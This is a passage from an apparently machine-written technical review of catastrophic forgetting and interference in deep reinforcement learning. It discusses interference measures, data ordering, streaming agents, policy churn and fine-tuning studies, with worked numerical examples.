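| Pairwise interference, Acrobot | 2 | 1 | 3= | 3= |

In a comparison of optimizers by Ashley and colleagues, Adam usually did badly, but it tied for first on pairwise interference in Mountain Car, where SGD came last. Activation overlap and retention gave conflicting results on the digit task, where RMSProp had more overlap than SGD with momentum but retained far more. The researchers conclude that overlap alone cannot explain forgetting.

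The step counts in Ashley's thesis make some of these differences less impressive. SGD scored best on relearning largely because it was slow at first, taking 106 steps to learn and 52 to relearn. RMSProp took 60 and 49, so it relearned in slightly fewer steps. RMSProp also needed the fewest steps to master the threes and fours, at 100, followed by SGD at 121, Adam at 162 and momentum at 192. Retention falls in the same order, so part of the apparent difference in forgetting may be a difference in how long each network trained on the new digits.

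For forgetting between tasks in supervised learning, Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting both retention and relearning. For forgetting within a task in reinforcement learning, they recommend reporting at least pairwise interference and advise against relying on activation overlap alone. They prefer pairwise interference because it agreed better with retention and relearning, but they could check this only in the supervised tests, so their recommendation for reinforcement learning has weaker support. In Acrobot, RMSProp learned the most accurate values but tied for last on pairwise interference. Ashley and colleagues ask for more work to validate their recommendations, and say that measuring forgetting in an agent that chooses its own actions remains an open problem.

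### A measure for agents that learn values

When an agent changes its policy, the true value of a state changes too, so a correct estimate can become wrong without any update to the network. An increase in error is therefore poor evidence of forgetting. Liu, White and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning*, avoided this problem by measuring how far the agent's policy falls short of the best possible one, a standard that stays fixed. However, they had to run many episodes before and after an update to estimate the shortfall.

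In their 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues instead held the policy still. They used a variant of the deep Q-network that keeps one policy for a set number of steps, called an iteration, and updates only its value estimates. It then switches to the policy that those estimates favour. Within an iteration, the question is whether an update brought the estimates closer to their own targets. The gap is the TD error, written δ:

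δ = reward + γ × estimated value of the next state and action − estimated value of the current ones

Chance can affect the reward and the next state, so the definition uses the expected TD error. For a state s and action a,

accuracy change at (s, a) = (expected δ after the update)² − (expected δ before it)²

A positive number means that the estimate got worse. The next step averages this over a buffer of past experience and replaces a negative average with zero:

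update interference = max(average accuracy change over the buffer, 0)

Update interference averages the changes across states before replacing negative values with zero, so gains in some states can still hide losses in others. If one estimate worsens by 0.5 and three others improve by 0.2 each, the average change is −0.025, so the update interference is zero.

Liu and colleagues then average update interference over each iteration, and average the results for the worst tenth of iterations. Suppose interference is 0.01 in 180 iterations and 1 in the other 20. The average over all iterations is about 0.11, but the average over the worst tenth is 1. They chose the worst tenth because a few bad iterations can destabilise learning. *CFA* (2026) uses a similar statistic for language models, averaging only the benchmarks on which a model's performance has fallen most, because an average over all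 of them can hide the collapse of one ability.

An agent usually sees only one outcome each time it acts, so it cannot calculate the expected TD error directly. It can average the squares of the TD errors it observes, but that average exceeds the square of the expected TD error by the variance of the target.

Suppose an action ends the episode with a reward of 0 or 2, each equally likely, and the network correctly estimates its value as 1. The TD errors are −1 and +1, so the expected error is 0 and the average squared error is 1. An update on other data then raises the estimate to 1.2. The errors become −1.2 and +0.8, so the square of the expected error rises from 0 to 0.04 and the average squared error rises from 1 to 1.04. Both rise by 0.04 because the variance of the errors is 1 before and after the update, so it cancels in the difference.

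This cancellation is exact when the agent uses a target network, a frozen copy of its network that supplies the next state's value throughout an iteration. It is also exact when the environment has no randomness, since the variance is then zero. Otherwise the update can change both the next state's estimate and the variance, but Liu and colleagues expect the change from a single update to be small and to shrink further when averaged over many states. Observed squared errors also take less computation than gradient alignment, because they require only one forward pass through the network for each stored experience, while gradient alignment also requires a backward pass.

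### How well interference tracks unstable performance

To test the measure, Liu and colleagues compared it with performance degradation, which is the agent's best performance so far minus its current performance. They again averaged the worst tenth of iterations. They kept the two quantities separate because value estimates can deteriorate for some time before the agent acts differently, and because an agent may temporarily give up reward to explore.

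The experiments used cart-pole and Acrobot, this time with agents that learned to act. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 to 512 units, and the buffers held 1,000 to 10,000 items. Combining these with three iteration lengths and ten runs of each setting gave 360 agents with target networks and 360 without. Each agent trained for 400 iterations, and the comparison covered the last 200.

Liu and colleagues found that among agents with target networks, those with more interference also degraded more. They show this correlation in a scatter plot and call it strong. Without target networks, most agents were unstable, and many reached the maximum possible degradation. Interference means little in such agents because they may have no knowledge to lose. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues first trained agents on stored data, then let them keep learning from their own actions. They again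 found a correlation, this time in four environments, though with several outliers.

This is reasonable evidence that the measure captures something relevant to stability, but it does not establish the cause. Liu and colleagues did not control for exploration or the buffers' contents, and they acknowledge that other factors also drive degradation, possibly including lost plasticity. They also found that a training method designed to reduce interference made agents more stable, which is better evidence of a causal link.

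The effect of target networks again depended on the experiment. In the 2023 tests, target networks reduced interference in both environments. In 2020, Liu and colleagues had found that target networks increased interference in cart-pole and reduced it in a two-room environment. Both the measure and the algorithm changed between the two papers, so either could explain the different results in cart-pole.

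### What a fair test must hold fixed

We can't tell directly from these numbers whether reinforcement learning forgets more. In Ashley and colleagues' tests, SGD finished Mountain Car with an average pairwise interference of about 171, while the values on the digits were below 1 in magnitude. The Mountain Car figure comes from squared errors in predicting steps, and the digit values come from a classification loss. Multiplying all rewards and value estimates by ten would make the Mountain Car figure a hundred times larger without changing what the agent should do. Retention has the same problem, since *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) defines it by test performance in ordinary continual learning and by reward in reinforcement learning.

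In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) offer one definition of forgetting for both supervised and reinforcement learning. If a classifier gives a photograph a 70% chance of showing a cat, they draw the label "cat" with 70% probability and train the classifier on the result. Labels drawn this way contain no new information, so training on them should leave the predictions unchanged on average, and any average change counts as forgetting. They applied the definition to classifiers and to a deep Q-network, but note that its absolute values depend on the domain, so the results are not on a common scale.

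The safest way to compare the two kinds of learning is to make both networks produce the same kind of output. Both could predict the value of the same states, on the same reward scale, and be given the same tests of retention and relearning. The networks should also have the same architecture, initial weights and optimiser, but the step size should be tuned separately for each kind of learning.

Holding the data fixed is harder. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) trained classifiers and agents with the same architectures on the same photographs, but the inputs and their order differed. The classifiers saw whole pictures, while the agents started with a small window at the centre and chose whether to move it or name the object.

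In another experiment, Bengio and colleagues recorded an expert agent playing Atari games and trained networks on the recordings, some towards fixed targets and others towards the networks' own changing estimates. This comes closer to a fair comparison, because the method of setting targets could be tested on the same experience. They also warn against comparing the alignment of loss gradients between supervised and reinforcement learning, because an agent's loss changes with its policy. They compare the gradients of the outputs instead, which is more stable but doesn't show whether an update helps or harms.

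Training on recordings from a fully trained expert removes one suspected cause of forgetting, the change in an agent's data as it learns. To keep that change in the comparison, an experimenter could record everything an agent sees from its first step and show it in the same order to a second network, with fixed, correct values as labels. If the second network forgets as much as the agent, the order and content of the experience are enough to explain the forgetting. If it forgets less, the agent's changing targets become the most likely cause. Tests that switch tasks must also keep task similarity the same in both settings, and *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have yet to quantify how similarity affects forgetting in agents.

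The networks must also receive the same number of updates on the new material, as the optimiser comparison showed. This conflicts with training each network to mastery, because the two may need different numbers of updates. A fair test can fix the number of updates and report each network's performance on the old material beforehand, since a network that never learned that material could otherwise be mistaken for one that forgot nothing.

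## Shuffled datasets and updates made step by step

The order of training examples can determine whether a network forgets, even when the examples, their overlap and how often each is used stay the same. A network with three fixed features, like the one used earlier to calculate overlap, shows how this happens.

Input x₁ has the features φ₁ = (1, 1, 0) and its correct output is +1. Input x₂ has the features φ₂ = (0, 1, 1) and its correct output is −1. The weights start at zero. The step size α is 0.5, so with these features one step corrects the whole error on the example it uses.

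Suppose training starts with a block of x₁. One step changes the weights to (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the output for x₁ to 1. Further steps on x₁ change nothing because no error remains. Training then moves to a block of x₂. The output for x₂ is 0.5, so the error is −1.5, and one step changes the weights to (0.5, −0.25, −0.75). The output for x₂ is now correct, but the output for x₁ has fallen to 0.25, an error of 0.75. More training on x₂ doesn't reduce that error, because x₂ has no error left and so causes no more updates.

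If the two inputs alternate instead, the first two steps are the same, but x₁ then returns:

| Step | Input | Size of its error before the step | Weights after the step | Error left on the other input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| 2 | x₂ | 1.5 | (0.5, −0.25, −0.75) | 0.75 |
| 3 | x₁ | 0.75 | (0.875, 0.125, −0.75) | 0.375 |
| 4 | x₂ | 0.375 | (0.875, −0.0625, −0.9375) | 0.1875 |

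From step 2 onwards, every switch halves the remaining error, because the cosine between the two sets of features is 0.5. The weights approach (1, 0, −1), which fits both inputs exactly. After ten steps on each input, the error on x₁ is about 0.000003 when the inputs alternate and 0.75 when they come in blocks.

Shuffling sometimes draws the same input twice in a row. If each draw is equally likely to be x₁ or x₂, half the draws repeat the previous input and change nothing, and the rest halve the error, so the error shrinks by a quarter per draw on average. Training in long blocks would also converge if the blocks kept alternating, but blocks of 1,000 steps halve the error only once every 1,000 steps, and in the meantime the network is wrong about whichever input is absent.

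Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, prove a general version of this. They consider a linear model that fits each task perfectly before moving to the next, and they assume that a single set of weights could fit all the tasks. With one example per task, this is the Kaczmarz method, which solves a system of equations by satisfying one equation at a time. Each fit moves the weights closer to the common solution or leaves them equally far from it. If the tasks keep returning, whether in a fixed cycle or at random, the average loss on the tasks already seen falls towards zero. Without that repetition, some sequences of tasks cause forgetting close to the worst possible.

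The order also affects which degree of overlap causes the most forgetting. Evron and colleagues find that after a single pass through two tasks, forgetting is worst when the tasks are moderately similar. After many repetitions, it is worst when the tasks are nearly aligned, because each switch then removes little of the error. If the cosine in the example above were 0.99, halving the error would take 69 switches.

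In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) prove that random ordering alone can prevent catastrophic forgetting in a long enough sequence of linear tasks, even if no task repeats. The proof again requires that one set of weights fits all the tasks, so that later tasks also carry information about earlier ones. It does not cover an agent whose targets change as it learns.

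### What a batch estimates

A batch that contains both x₁ and x₂ avoids most of the conflict. With the weights at zero, x₁ pushes them along (1, 1, 0) and x₂ pushes them along (0, −1, −1). The average is (0.5, 0, −0.5), because the two pushes on the shared middle weight cancel, and it points directly toward the solution. Each such step reduces both errors by a quarter, the same average rate as with single shuffled draws, but without improving one output at the expense of the other.

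A shuffled batch gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the gradient of the whole objective. A run of similar examples estimates the gradient of only part of the objective, and adding more examples from the same run only makes the estimate of that part more precise. If the gradients in a batch of 32 have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, averaging them removes about as much noise as averaging 1.1 independent gradients.

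Han, Gokay and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients*, measured how much performance drops when training data comes in order, in a setting without rewards. They trained networks to fill in hidden patches of short videos of people handling objects. They then froze each network and tested how accurately a single linear layer could classify the action from the network's features, with 174 possible actions. Training on shuffled clips gave an accuracy of 19.0%.

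Two other runs took the clips in time order. Both used exactly the same clips and differed only in how they grouped them:

- With neighbouring clips of the same video in one batch, so that the next batch mostly moved on to other videos, accuracy was 16.4%.
- With one clip from each of many videos in a batch, and the following clips of those videos in the next, accuracy was 9.5%.

Similarity between successive batches therefore did more harm than similarity within a batch. The size of the effect depends on the data, though. On a second collection of videos, the three accuracies were 20.3%, 19.3% and 18.7%. These scores measure how good the features were at the end of training, which either forgetting or poor learning from the start could lower.

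In another experiment, Han and colleagues used a network pretrained on photographs, which could classify them with 74.4% accuracy by comparing each one with its nearest neighbours. After one pass, in order, through a 110-minute video of a walk around Venice, its accuracy was 1.8%. When they repeated the pass with an optimiser that removes from each gradient the part pointing along the running average of recent gradients, accuracy fell only to 51.8%. The video and its order were the same, so repeated updates in one direction caused much of the loss. With the standard optimiser, however, the network was too damaged to continue training, which looks more like a breakdown than the simple overwriting of x₁ by x₂.

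### How an agent's experience arrives

An agent's experience resembles the video more than the shuffled clips. One time step after the simulated ant lifts a leg, its body is in almost the same position. Suppose some measurement, such as the height of the ant's body, has a correlation of 0.99 with its value one step earlier, 0.99² with its value two steps earlier, and so on. For estimating the average height, 1,000 successive steps are then worth only about five independent observations:

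1,000 × (1 − 0.99) / (1 + 0.99) ≈ 5

An episode may also stay in one region from beginning to end. An agent that has just begun to explore a maze can spend whole episodes near the entrance, and during those episodes its network isn't trained on anything further in. Over a longer period, the regions it visits also shift as its policy changes.

Neighbouring states also tend to have similar values. If the network's estimate is too low for one state, it is probably too low for the next, so successive updates push the outputs for other states in the same direction, and these side effects add up. In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) argue that such correlated experience makes networks overfit their most recent trajectories.

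A classifier that sees each labelled example once, in the order in which tasks arrive, has the same difficulty, so the problem is not specific to rewards. *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) notes that forgetting is particularly pronounced in this kind of supervised learning because the learner cannot go back to past examples. In the paper's experiments, image classifiers given less data per task were more accurate and lost less of their performance on earlier tasks. This fits the worked example, in which long blocks are the problem, although shorter blocks also change how much the network learns in total.

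### After every step, every episode, or from a mixed batch

An agent's designer can choose how much experience goes into each update. The main options differ in batch size, in how alike the examples are, and in how often training uses each one:

| Schedule | Examples per update | Resemblance | Uses of each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 1 | Successive updates are nearly alike | 1 |
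| After every episode, or a fixed stretch of experience | Often hundreds or thousands | High between neighbours; the whole batch may come from one region | One or several |
| Mixed batch from stored experience | Often dozens or hundreds | Low, within the limits of what the store holds | Many |
| Shuffled supervised dataset, for comparison | Often dozens or hundreds | Only by chance | Often dozens |

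Proximal policy optimization commonly gathers 2,048 steps before it updates. An algorithm that instead samples from a replay buffer, with a batch size of 64 and one update per step, uses each stored step 64 times on average before discarding it, regardless of the buffer's size.

Updating after every step can reduce error faster than averaging updates over an episode. Suppose every episode consists of ten steps at x₁ followed by ten at x₂. After the first episode, a network that updates after each step has an error of 0.75 on x₁ and none on x₂, while a network that makes one averaged update per episode has an error of 0.75 on both. After five episodes, the step-by-step network's error on x₁ is 0.003, while the averaging network's error is still 0.24 on each input. The averaging network learned less from the same experience because it made only one update from every twenty steps. The step-by-step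 network did not forget x₁ for long because x₁ returned in every episode.

If five episodes consist only of x₁ and the next five only of x₂, both networks end with an error of 0.75 on x₁. Averaging over an episode doesn't help here because each episode contains only one of the two inputs. A mixed batch gives a lower error if it still includes examples from the earlier episodes.

Liu and colleagues trained agents without target networks on batches 10 to 40 times larger than usual, drawn from a store of 10,000 steps. This did not reliably reduce interference and sometimes increased it. A larger batch gives a better estimate of the average gradient over the store, but it cannot add experience that the store lacks or stop the targets from changing.

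### Two rooms and two kinds of features

In the two-room experiment by Liu and colleagues, the agent's experience comes in two large blocks. The rooms are unconnected grids of 20 by 20 squares. In room one, the agent starts at the top left and should reach the bottom right as fast as it can. In room two, it starts at the bottom right and should reach the top left. A square near the goal in one room is far from the goal in the other, so the agent has to learn opposite values as well as opposite actions for the two rooms.

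In one experiment, researchers teleport a deep Q-network agent from room one to room two a third of the way through training, and its performance in room one collapses even though its input includes the room number. Both rooms share the same positions, and the same network processes them, so corrections learned in room two also affect room one, where they are wrong.

The other agent uses linear Q-learning, which also estimates the value of each action but learns only one layer of weights over fixed features. The features come from tile coding, which lays several grids over the input space, each shifted slightly from the others. Each cell, or tile, is a feature that equals 1 when the input falls inside it and 0 otherwise. The value estimate is the sum of the weights of the active tiles, one from each grid.

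In tile coding with eight grids, two neighbouring positions might share six active tiles. The inner product of their features is then 6 and each squared length is 8, so a correction at one position changes the estimate at the other by three quarters as much. Two distant positions share no tiles, so a correction at one does not change the estimate at the other.

Liu and colleagues use completely separate tiles for the two rooms, so no update in room two can change a value in room one. The linear agent therefore keeps its performance in room one and can still generalise within each room.

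This protection depends on the designer knowing which inputs to keep apart, and it takes a lot of memory when the input has many dimensions. With ten intervals per dimension, a grid has 100 tiles in two dimensions and a million in six. A full set of tiles for an image with thousands of pixels would be too large to store, which is one reason to use a deep network despite the interference.

The agent has no control over which room it is in, so the experiment does not show that agents produce such blocks of experience themselves. The comparison also varies the representation while keeping the order of experience the same. To isolate the effect of order, one would switch the same deep Q-network between the rooms after every episode. The worked example suggests that the network would then retain much more of what it learned in room one, provided it can represent both rooms.

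### Learning from one transition at a time

The most difficult schedule is streaming deep reinforcement learning, in which an agent updates its network from each transition (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) and then discards the transition. Early reinforcement learning algorithms also worked this way, but they used lookup tables or linear functions. With deep networks, the approach mostly failed until 2024, when two groups found ways to make it stable.

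Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, call the failure the "stream barrier". They took three standard algorithms, the deep Q-network, proximal policy optimization and soft actor-critic (SAC), and limited each update to a single transition. Across 58 Atari games and 50 tasks in controlling simulated bodies, the typical score was close to that of random play, even though they picked the best of 30 settings for each task. Older streaming algorithms did no better when given deep networks. Restoring the stored experience and the batches restored learning.

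Learning can fail without any forgetting, so this failure need not mean that each transition erases what the network learned from the last. Suppose the network in the worked example trains on x₁ alone, with a step size of 1.5 instead of 0.5. The first step overshoots and takes the error from 1 to −2. The next two take it to 4 and then to −8. The output diverges even though the network has seen no other input and has nothing to forget. If it had learned x₂ first, the same steps could also have ruined its output for x₂. A retention test would then have registered forgetting, although the underlying fault was the step size.

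The remedies suggest that instability of this kind caused much of the failure. Elsayed and colleagues rescale the observations and rewards, and normalise the values inside each layer so that they stay in a steady range. They also limit every update. The optimiser in their 2024 version, called overshooting-bounded gradient descent, lowers the step size whenever the TD error or the recent gradients are large. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, give the rule as

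step size = min(α, 1 / (κ × max(|δ|, 1) × ‖z‖₁))

Here δ is the TD error, κ is a constant that sets how strongly the rule limits the step size, and z is the eligibility trace, a fading sum of recent gradients that lets a reward adjust the estimates for several preceding states. ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the trace's entries. With α = 1, κ = 2, δ = 10 and ‖z‖₁ = 50, the step size drops from 1 to 0.001. In a 2026 revision, Elsayed and colleagues replaced this optimiser with one that prevents any single weight from moving by more than α in one update. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another method, which sets the step size according to how much the network's output should change.

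Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues (2024) reached a similar diagnosis in *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers*, using a different algorithm, Action Value Gradient. They attribute the difficulty to large and noisy gradients, which a batch would smooth out. Their algorithm normalises the observations and the features in the last hidden layer, and divides each TD error by a running estimate of its typical scale. It learned simulated tasks, often about as well as batch methods, and then learned on a real robot arm and a mobile robot.

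Both groups' agents received experience in its natural order, used each transition for one update, and still learned. Correlated experience therefore does not by itself prevent a deep network from learning tasks like these, though it may slow learning. Nilaksh and colleagues improved on existing streaming agents by also training the network to predict its own future internal representations. On such correlated data, this extra training was unstable until they removed the part of each of its gradients that repeated earlier ones.

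The success of these agents is weaker evidence about forgetting. Most of the tasks restart each episode from similar states, so old situations keep returning, as x₁ does under alternation. Some of the remedies may also reduce interference directly. Elsayed and colleagues begin training with few connections into each unit, partly so that an update for one input changes the outputs for dissimilar inputs less. They also suggest that limiting the size of updates may somewhat reduce forgetting. We can't tell from a high final score how much is due to these effects and how much to greater stability.

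One experiment by Elsayed and colleagues comes closer to testing memory. A simulated ant walked for 20 million steps on a floor that switched between high and very low friction every 2 million steps. Each time a floor returned, their streaming agent did at least as well as on its previous visit. But the comparison used the average reward over the last quarter of each visit, after the agent had practised for 1.5 million steps. They say they cannot tell from their results whether the agent remembered how to walk on that floor or learned again. The reward in the first few episodes after each switch, before much relearning, would be more informative.

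SAC, which trained from a store of a million transitions, collapsed after the first change of floor and never recovered. Experience from the old floor probably interfered with its learning at first, but this cannot explain why it was still failing after the store had filled with new experience. Stored data can evidently hinder learning when the environment changes, even though they protect old knowledge in a stable environment.

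Vitchutripop and colleagues tested streaming agents on simulated robots that had already learned a task by batch training. After 500,000 steps under the original conditions, a four-legged robot's leg got stuck, the floor became slippery or the goals moved, and the agent had 1.5 million steps to adapt. With the stuck leg, the pretrained policy reached the goal in 6% of trials. The best streaming agent's success rate peaked at 97% on average, against 49% for the better of two versions of proximal policy optimization trained in batches. A streaming agent that used the Adam optimiser peaked at 19%, so the optimiser mattered more than whether the agent learned from batches or from single transitions.

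These results are about learning new conditions. Vitchutripop and colleagues deliberately left forgetting out of their analysis, so their success rates do not show whether the robot could still walk normally once its leg worked again.

The results were more worrying when a robot arm had to push a cube to a new goal. All four streaming agents improved after the goal moved, and the best one peaked at a success rate of 78%, but they then declined slowly to around 20%. The goal moved only once, so a further change in the task cannot explain the decline. It could have come from interference between nearby cube positions, unstable updates or lost plasticity. One way to help separate these would be to save the network at its peak and train a copy further on shuffled experience from the same task. If the copy kept its success rate, the order of the data would be the likely cause.

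## How the agent's own behaviour changes its training data

An agent's training data can change even when its task does not, because its policy determines which states it visits. The visitation distribution d_π(s) is the share of its time steps that an agent following policy π spends in state s. If the agent trains equally on every step it takes, each state counts in proportion to that share:

average update = sum over all states s of d_π(s) × (the update computed at s)

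A state that the agent never visits contributes nothing to this sum. Updates for other states can still change the network's output for that state, and the agent gathers no new experience there to correct the error. Each update also changes the policy, which leads the agent to different states, and the next updates come from those states.

A small change in policy can greatly change how often an agent visits a state. Suppose a room lies 30 steps from the start and one wrong step ends the episode. An agent that chooses correctly at 99% of steps reaches the room in 74% of episodes. If its accuracy falls to 90%, it reaches the room in only 4% of episodes, so training on the room almost stops.

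Some errors also keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct them. Suppose an agent correctly values door A at 1 and door B at 0.5, and an update for some other state lowers its estimate for A to 0.4. The agent now takes door B, receives the 0.5 it expected and learns nothing about A. If it picks a door at random 1% of the time, it tries A about once in 200 visits. An overestimate is easier to correct. If the update had instead raised the estimate for B to 1.2, the agent would have taken B, received 0.5 and lowered the estimate.

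Unlike a reinforcement learning agent, a classifier trained on a fixed labelled dataset doesn't influence which examples it sees. An image classifier, for example, sees each photograph equally often, whatever answers it gives. If it starts to get one wrong, that photograph still returns on the next pass, usually producing a larger error and therefore a larger correction.

### Change in the environment and change in the agent

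In several experiments described earlier, the data changed because the experimenters changed the task, regardless of what the agent had learned. Liu and colleagues moved their agent to a second room, and Elsayed and colleagues changed the friction of the floor.

One way to separate the two causes is to ask whether the mix of states would keep shifting if the policy stopped changing. If so, the environment is causing the shift; otherwise, the agent's learning is. For example, learning causes the shift when the simulated ant stumbles less often as it learns to run. Ashley and colleagues' Mountain Car and Acrobot tests had no shift of this kind because a fixed rule chose the actions.

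### Skills that the agent needs late

The loop is especially damaging when an agent already has a skill but must learn something else before it can use that skill. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues studied this in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) by fine-tuning pretrained agents on tasks that did not change. They divide a task's states into "close" ones, which the agent meets from the start, and "far" ones, which it can reach only through the close ones. While the agent trains on the close states, interference can destroy what it knew about the far ones.

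"Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem" describes two ways a pretrained agent can forget skills because it seldom visits the states where it uses them. In a state-coverage gap, the agent handles the later states of a task well but has never learned the early ones it must pass through first. In an imperfect-cloning gap, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of an expert and is competent in both early and late states, but its small mistakes accumulate, so it seldom gets far enough to practise the later skills.

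Their simplest example is an agent that walks along a line to fetch an apple and then walks home. Its input is a single number o, negative on the way out and positive on the way back. It has two weights, w and b, and steps right with probability σ(w·o + b), where the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability.

Suppose o is −0.5 on the way out and 0.5 on the way back, and the agent has trained only on the way back, reaching w = −1.2 and b = −2.4. It correctly steps left 95% of the time on the way back, but steps right only 14% of the time on the way out. If it then trains only on the way out, w falls by 0.5 for every 1 that b rises. By the time the agent steps right 95% of the time on the way out, w is −3.12 and b is 1.44. It now steps left only 53% of the time on the way back, so it has lost almost all of its original skill. The network has enough capacity for both skills, since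 w = −6 and b = 0 would give 95% in both directions.

If the agent had often reached the apple during this training, practising the way back would have counteracted the change. Wołczyk and colleagues found that forgetting was worse the further away they placed the apple, because the agent was less likely to reach it early in training. Forgetting was also worse when the inputs for the two directions were closer together, which makes the agent rely more on the shared weight b.

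The same problem occurs in much larger networks. In one experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, researchers pretrained an agent on the seventh room and those after it, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from the first room. Its success rate in room seven, which they tested separately, dropped considerably while it was learning the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover when the agent reached room seven again, after about 20 million steps, but never returned to its original level.

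In another test, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall, in that order. The pretrained network could do the last two tasks every time. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success rate on the final task had fallen to zero, although it still gave high probability to some of the right actions. Over the whole run, the fine-tuned network did no better than one that started from random weights.

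Two variations of the robot experiment suggest that the timing of visits is the cause. In the first, Wołczyk and colleagues measured how much pretraining sped up learning, on a scale from 0 (no benefit) to 1 (the maximum). For the bolt task, the benefit was 0.28 when one new task came first, 0.15 with two, and 0.03 with three or four. The estimates are uncertain, but the pattern matches the apple example. In the second variation, the two familiar tasks came first, and the robot did not forget them, because it had to practise them in every episode before it could reach the new ones.

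NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, provides an example of the imperfect-cloning gap. A network pretrained to imitate an expert program on 115 billion game transitions scored about 5,200 points, but it rarely left the first level, whereas the expert went deeper. Plain fine-tuning reduced the network's score to 647, below the 776 of a network trained from scratch.

Wołczyk and colleagues then added methods for retaining the old skills:

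- Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most to the pretrained network, gave a score of 3,976.
- Behavioural cloning, which keeps the network's choices close to earlier ones in a stored set of states, gave 7,610.
- Kickstarting, which keeps its choices close to the pretrained network's in the states it currently visits, gave 10,588.

These gains support the view that forgetting caused much of the failure. However, the retention runs also left out a term that encourages varied actions, and this may explain part of the difference.

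Behavioural cloning and kickstarting differ mainly in which states they protect. Kickstarting scored higher overall, but it was poor at preserving the network's skill at a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon, which the agent did not reach early in fine-tuning. Behavioural cloning kept training the network on stored examples of the puzzle. On the robot tasks, behavioural cloning completed all four stages in 80% of attempts, while kickstarting failed because it also preserved the network's untrained behaviour in the new stages.

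These experiments show that an agent can forget even when its task stays the same. They are weaker evidence about agents that learn from scratch, which start with no skills for the later parts of the task to lose. In the state-coverage tests, the experimenters also created the initial mismatch by pretraining on only part of the task.

### How quickly the preferred action changes

The visits in these experiments shifted over thousands or millions of steps, but an agent's policy can change much faster. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often one update changes the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value, in states from the replay buffer. In DoubleDQN, a variant of the deep Q-network, each update used only 32 transitions but changed the greedy action in about 9% of states on average across 15 Atari games. In R2D2, a larger agent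 with a recurrent network, the figure was about 6%.

Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number was about one. At that rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action an average of about a million times in each state.

For comparison, they trained a classifier on handwritten digits. Its preferred label for an average picture changed about ten times over 1,000 to 10,000 training updates, so each update changed the label for about 0.1% to 1% of pictures on average. They caution that the two settings are not directly comparable because the tasks and networks differ.

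Policy churn can occur without forgetting. If two actions have estimated values of 1.00 and 0.99, a change of 0.02 in one of them can reverse their order with little effect on the reward. In Pong, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states after the agent was playing almost perfectly. In a small game of catching a falling ball, most of the changes late in training occurred in states where the choice of action made no difference.

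Schaul and colleagues attribute the churn to noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state. Churn remained high when they continued training a trained agent on data from a frozen copy of its policy, so the agent's changing data was not the main cause. It also remained high when they replaced the changing targets with the returns the agent had received. It dropped sharply only when they replaced deep learning with a linear function. Churn can therefore occur without the loop between behaviour and data, although it can also drive that loop.

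Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn more generally as the change in a network's outputs for inputs outside the training batch. For a small update to a value network, the earlier interference formula approximates the size of this change, with the TD error as the error term. They also describe how churn can build up in agents with separate value and policy networks, because a change in the value estimates alters which actions look best, and a change in the policy alters which values the next update uses. In their tests, penalising output changes on a second batch of data reduced churn and improved learning.

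Churn can also help an agent by making it try different actions. Schaul and colleagues found that DoubleDQN often learned well without any deliberately random actions. When they instead let an older copy of the network choose the actions, still without random ones, this removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour and performance collapsed in most games. Refreshing the copy about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit, so an agent seems to need far less churn than ordinary training produces. These findings may therefore be compatible with Tang and Berseth's result.

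### Why fixing the data is not enough

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) found that agents usually learn less well from another agent's data than from their own, even though an agent's behaviour can spoil its own data. The paper trained two DoubleDQN agents on identical batches in the same order, but only the active agent's actions generated the data. The passive agent generally failed to learn well from experience that was sufficient for the active one.

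In a second version of the experiment, one agent was trained, then frozen and left to keep playing while a copy with the same weights trained on the resulting data. The policy generating the data no longer changed, which removed the loop between learning and data. Although the copy started with a good policy, its performance decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this mainly to actions that appear rarely in the data. The network can overestimate such an action, and a passive agent can't discover the error by trying it, as the active agent does with door B. The passive agent did better relative to the active one when the active agent acted at random more often, which is consistent with this explanation.

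A fixed set of experience gives less protection against forgetting than a fixed labelled dataset. Training on the label "cat" raises a classifier's score for "cat" and lowers its scores for everything else, whereas a transition shows only the result of the action taken and doesn't correct the agent's value estimates for the other actions. The agent's control over its data can cause forgetting, but it also lets the agent find and correct its errors.

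### The same answers in two orders

Researchers can find out how much forgetting comes from the changing data alone by recording what a learning agent produces and training another network on it in a different order. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*. They define endogenous forgetting as the loss of earlier abilities when the task and the set of questions stay fixed but the model's own learning changes the data it trains on.

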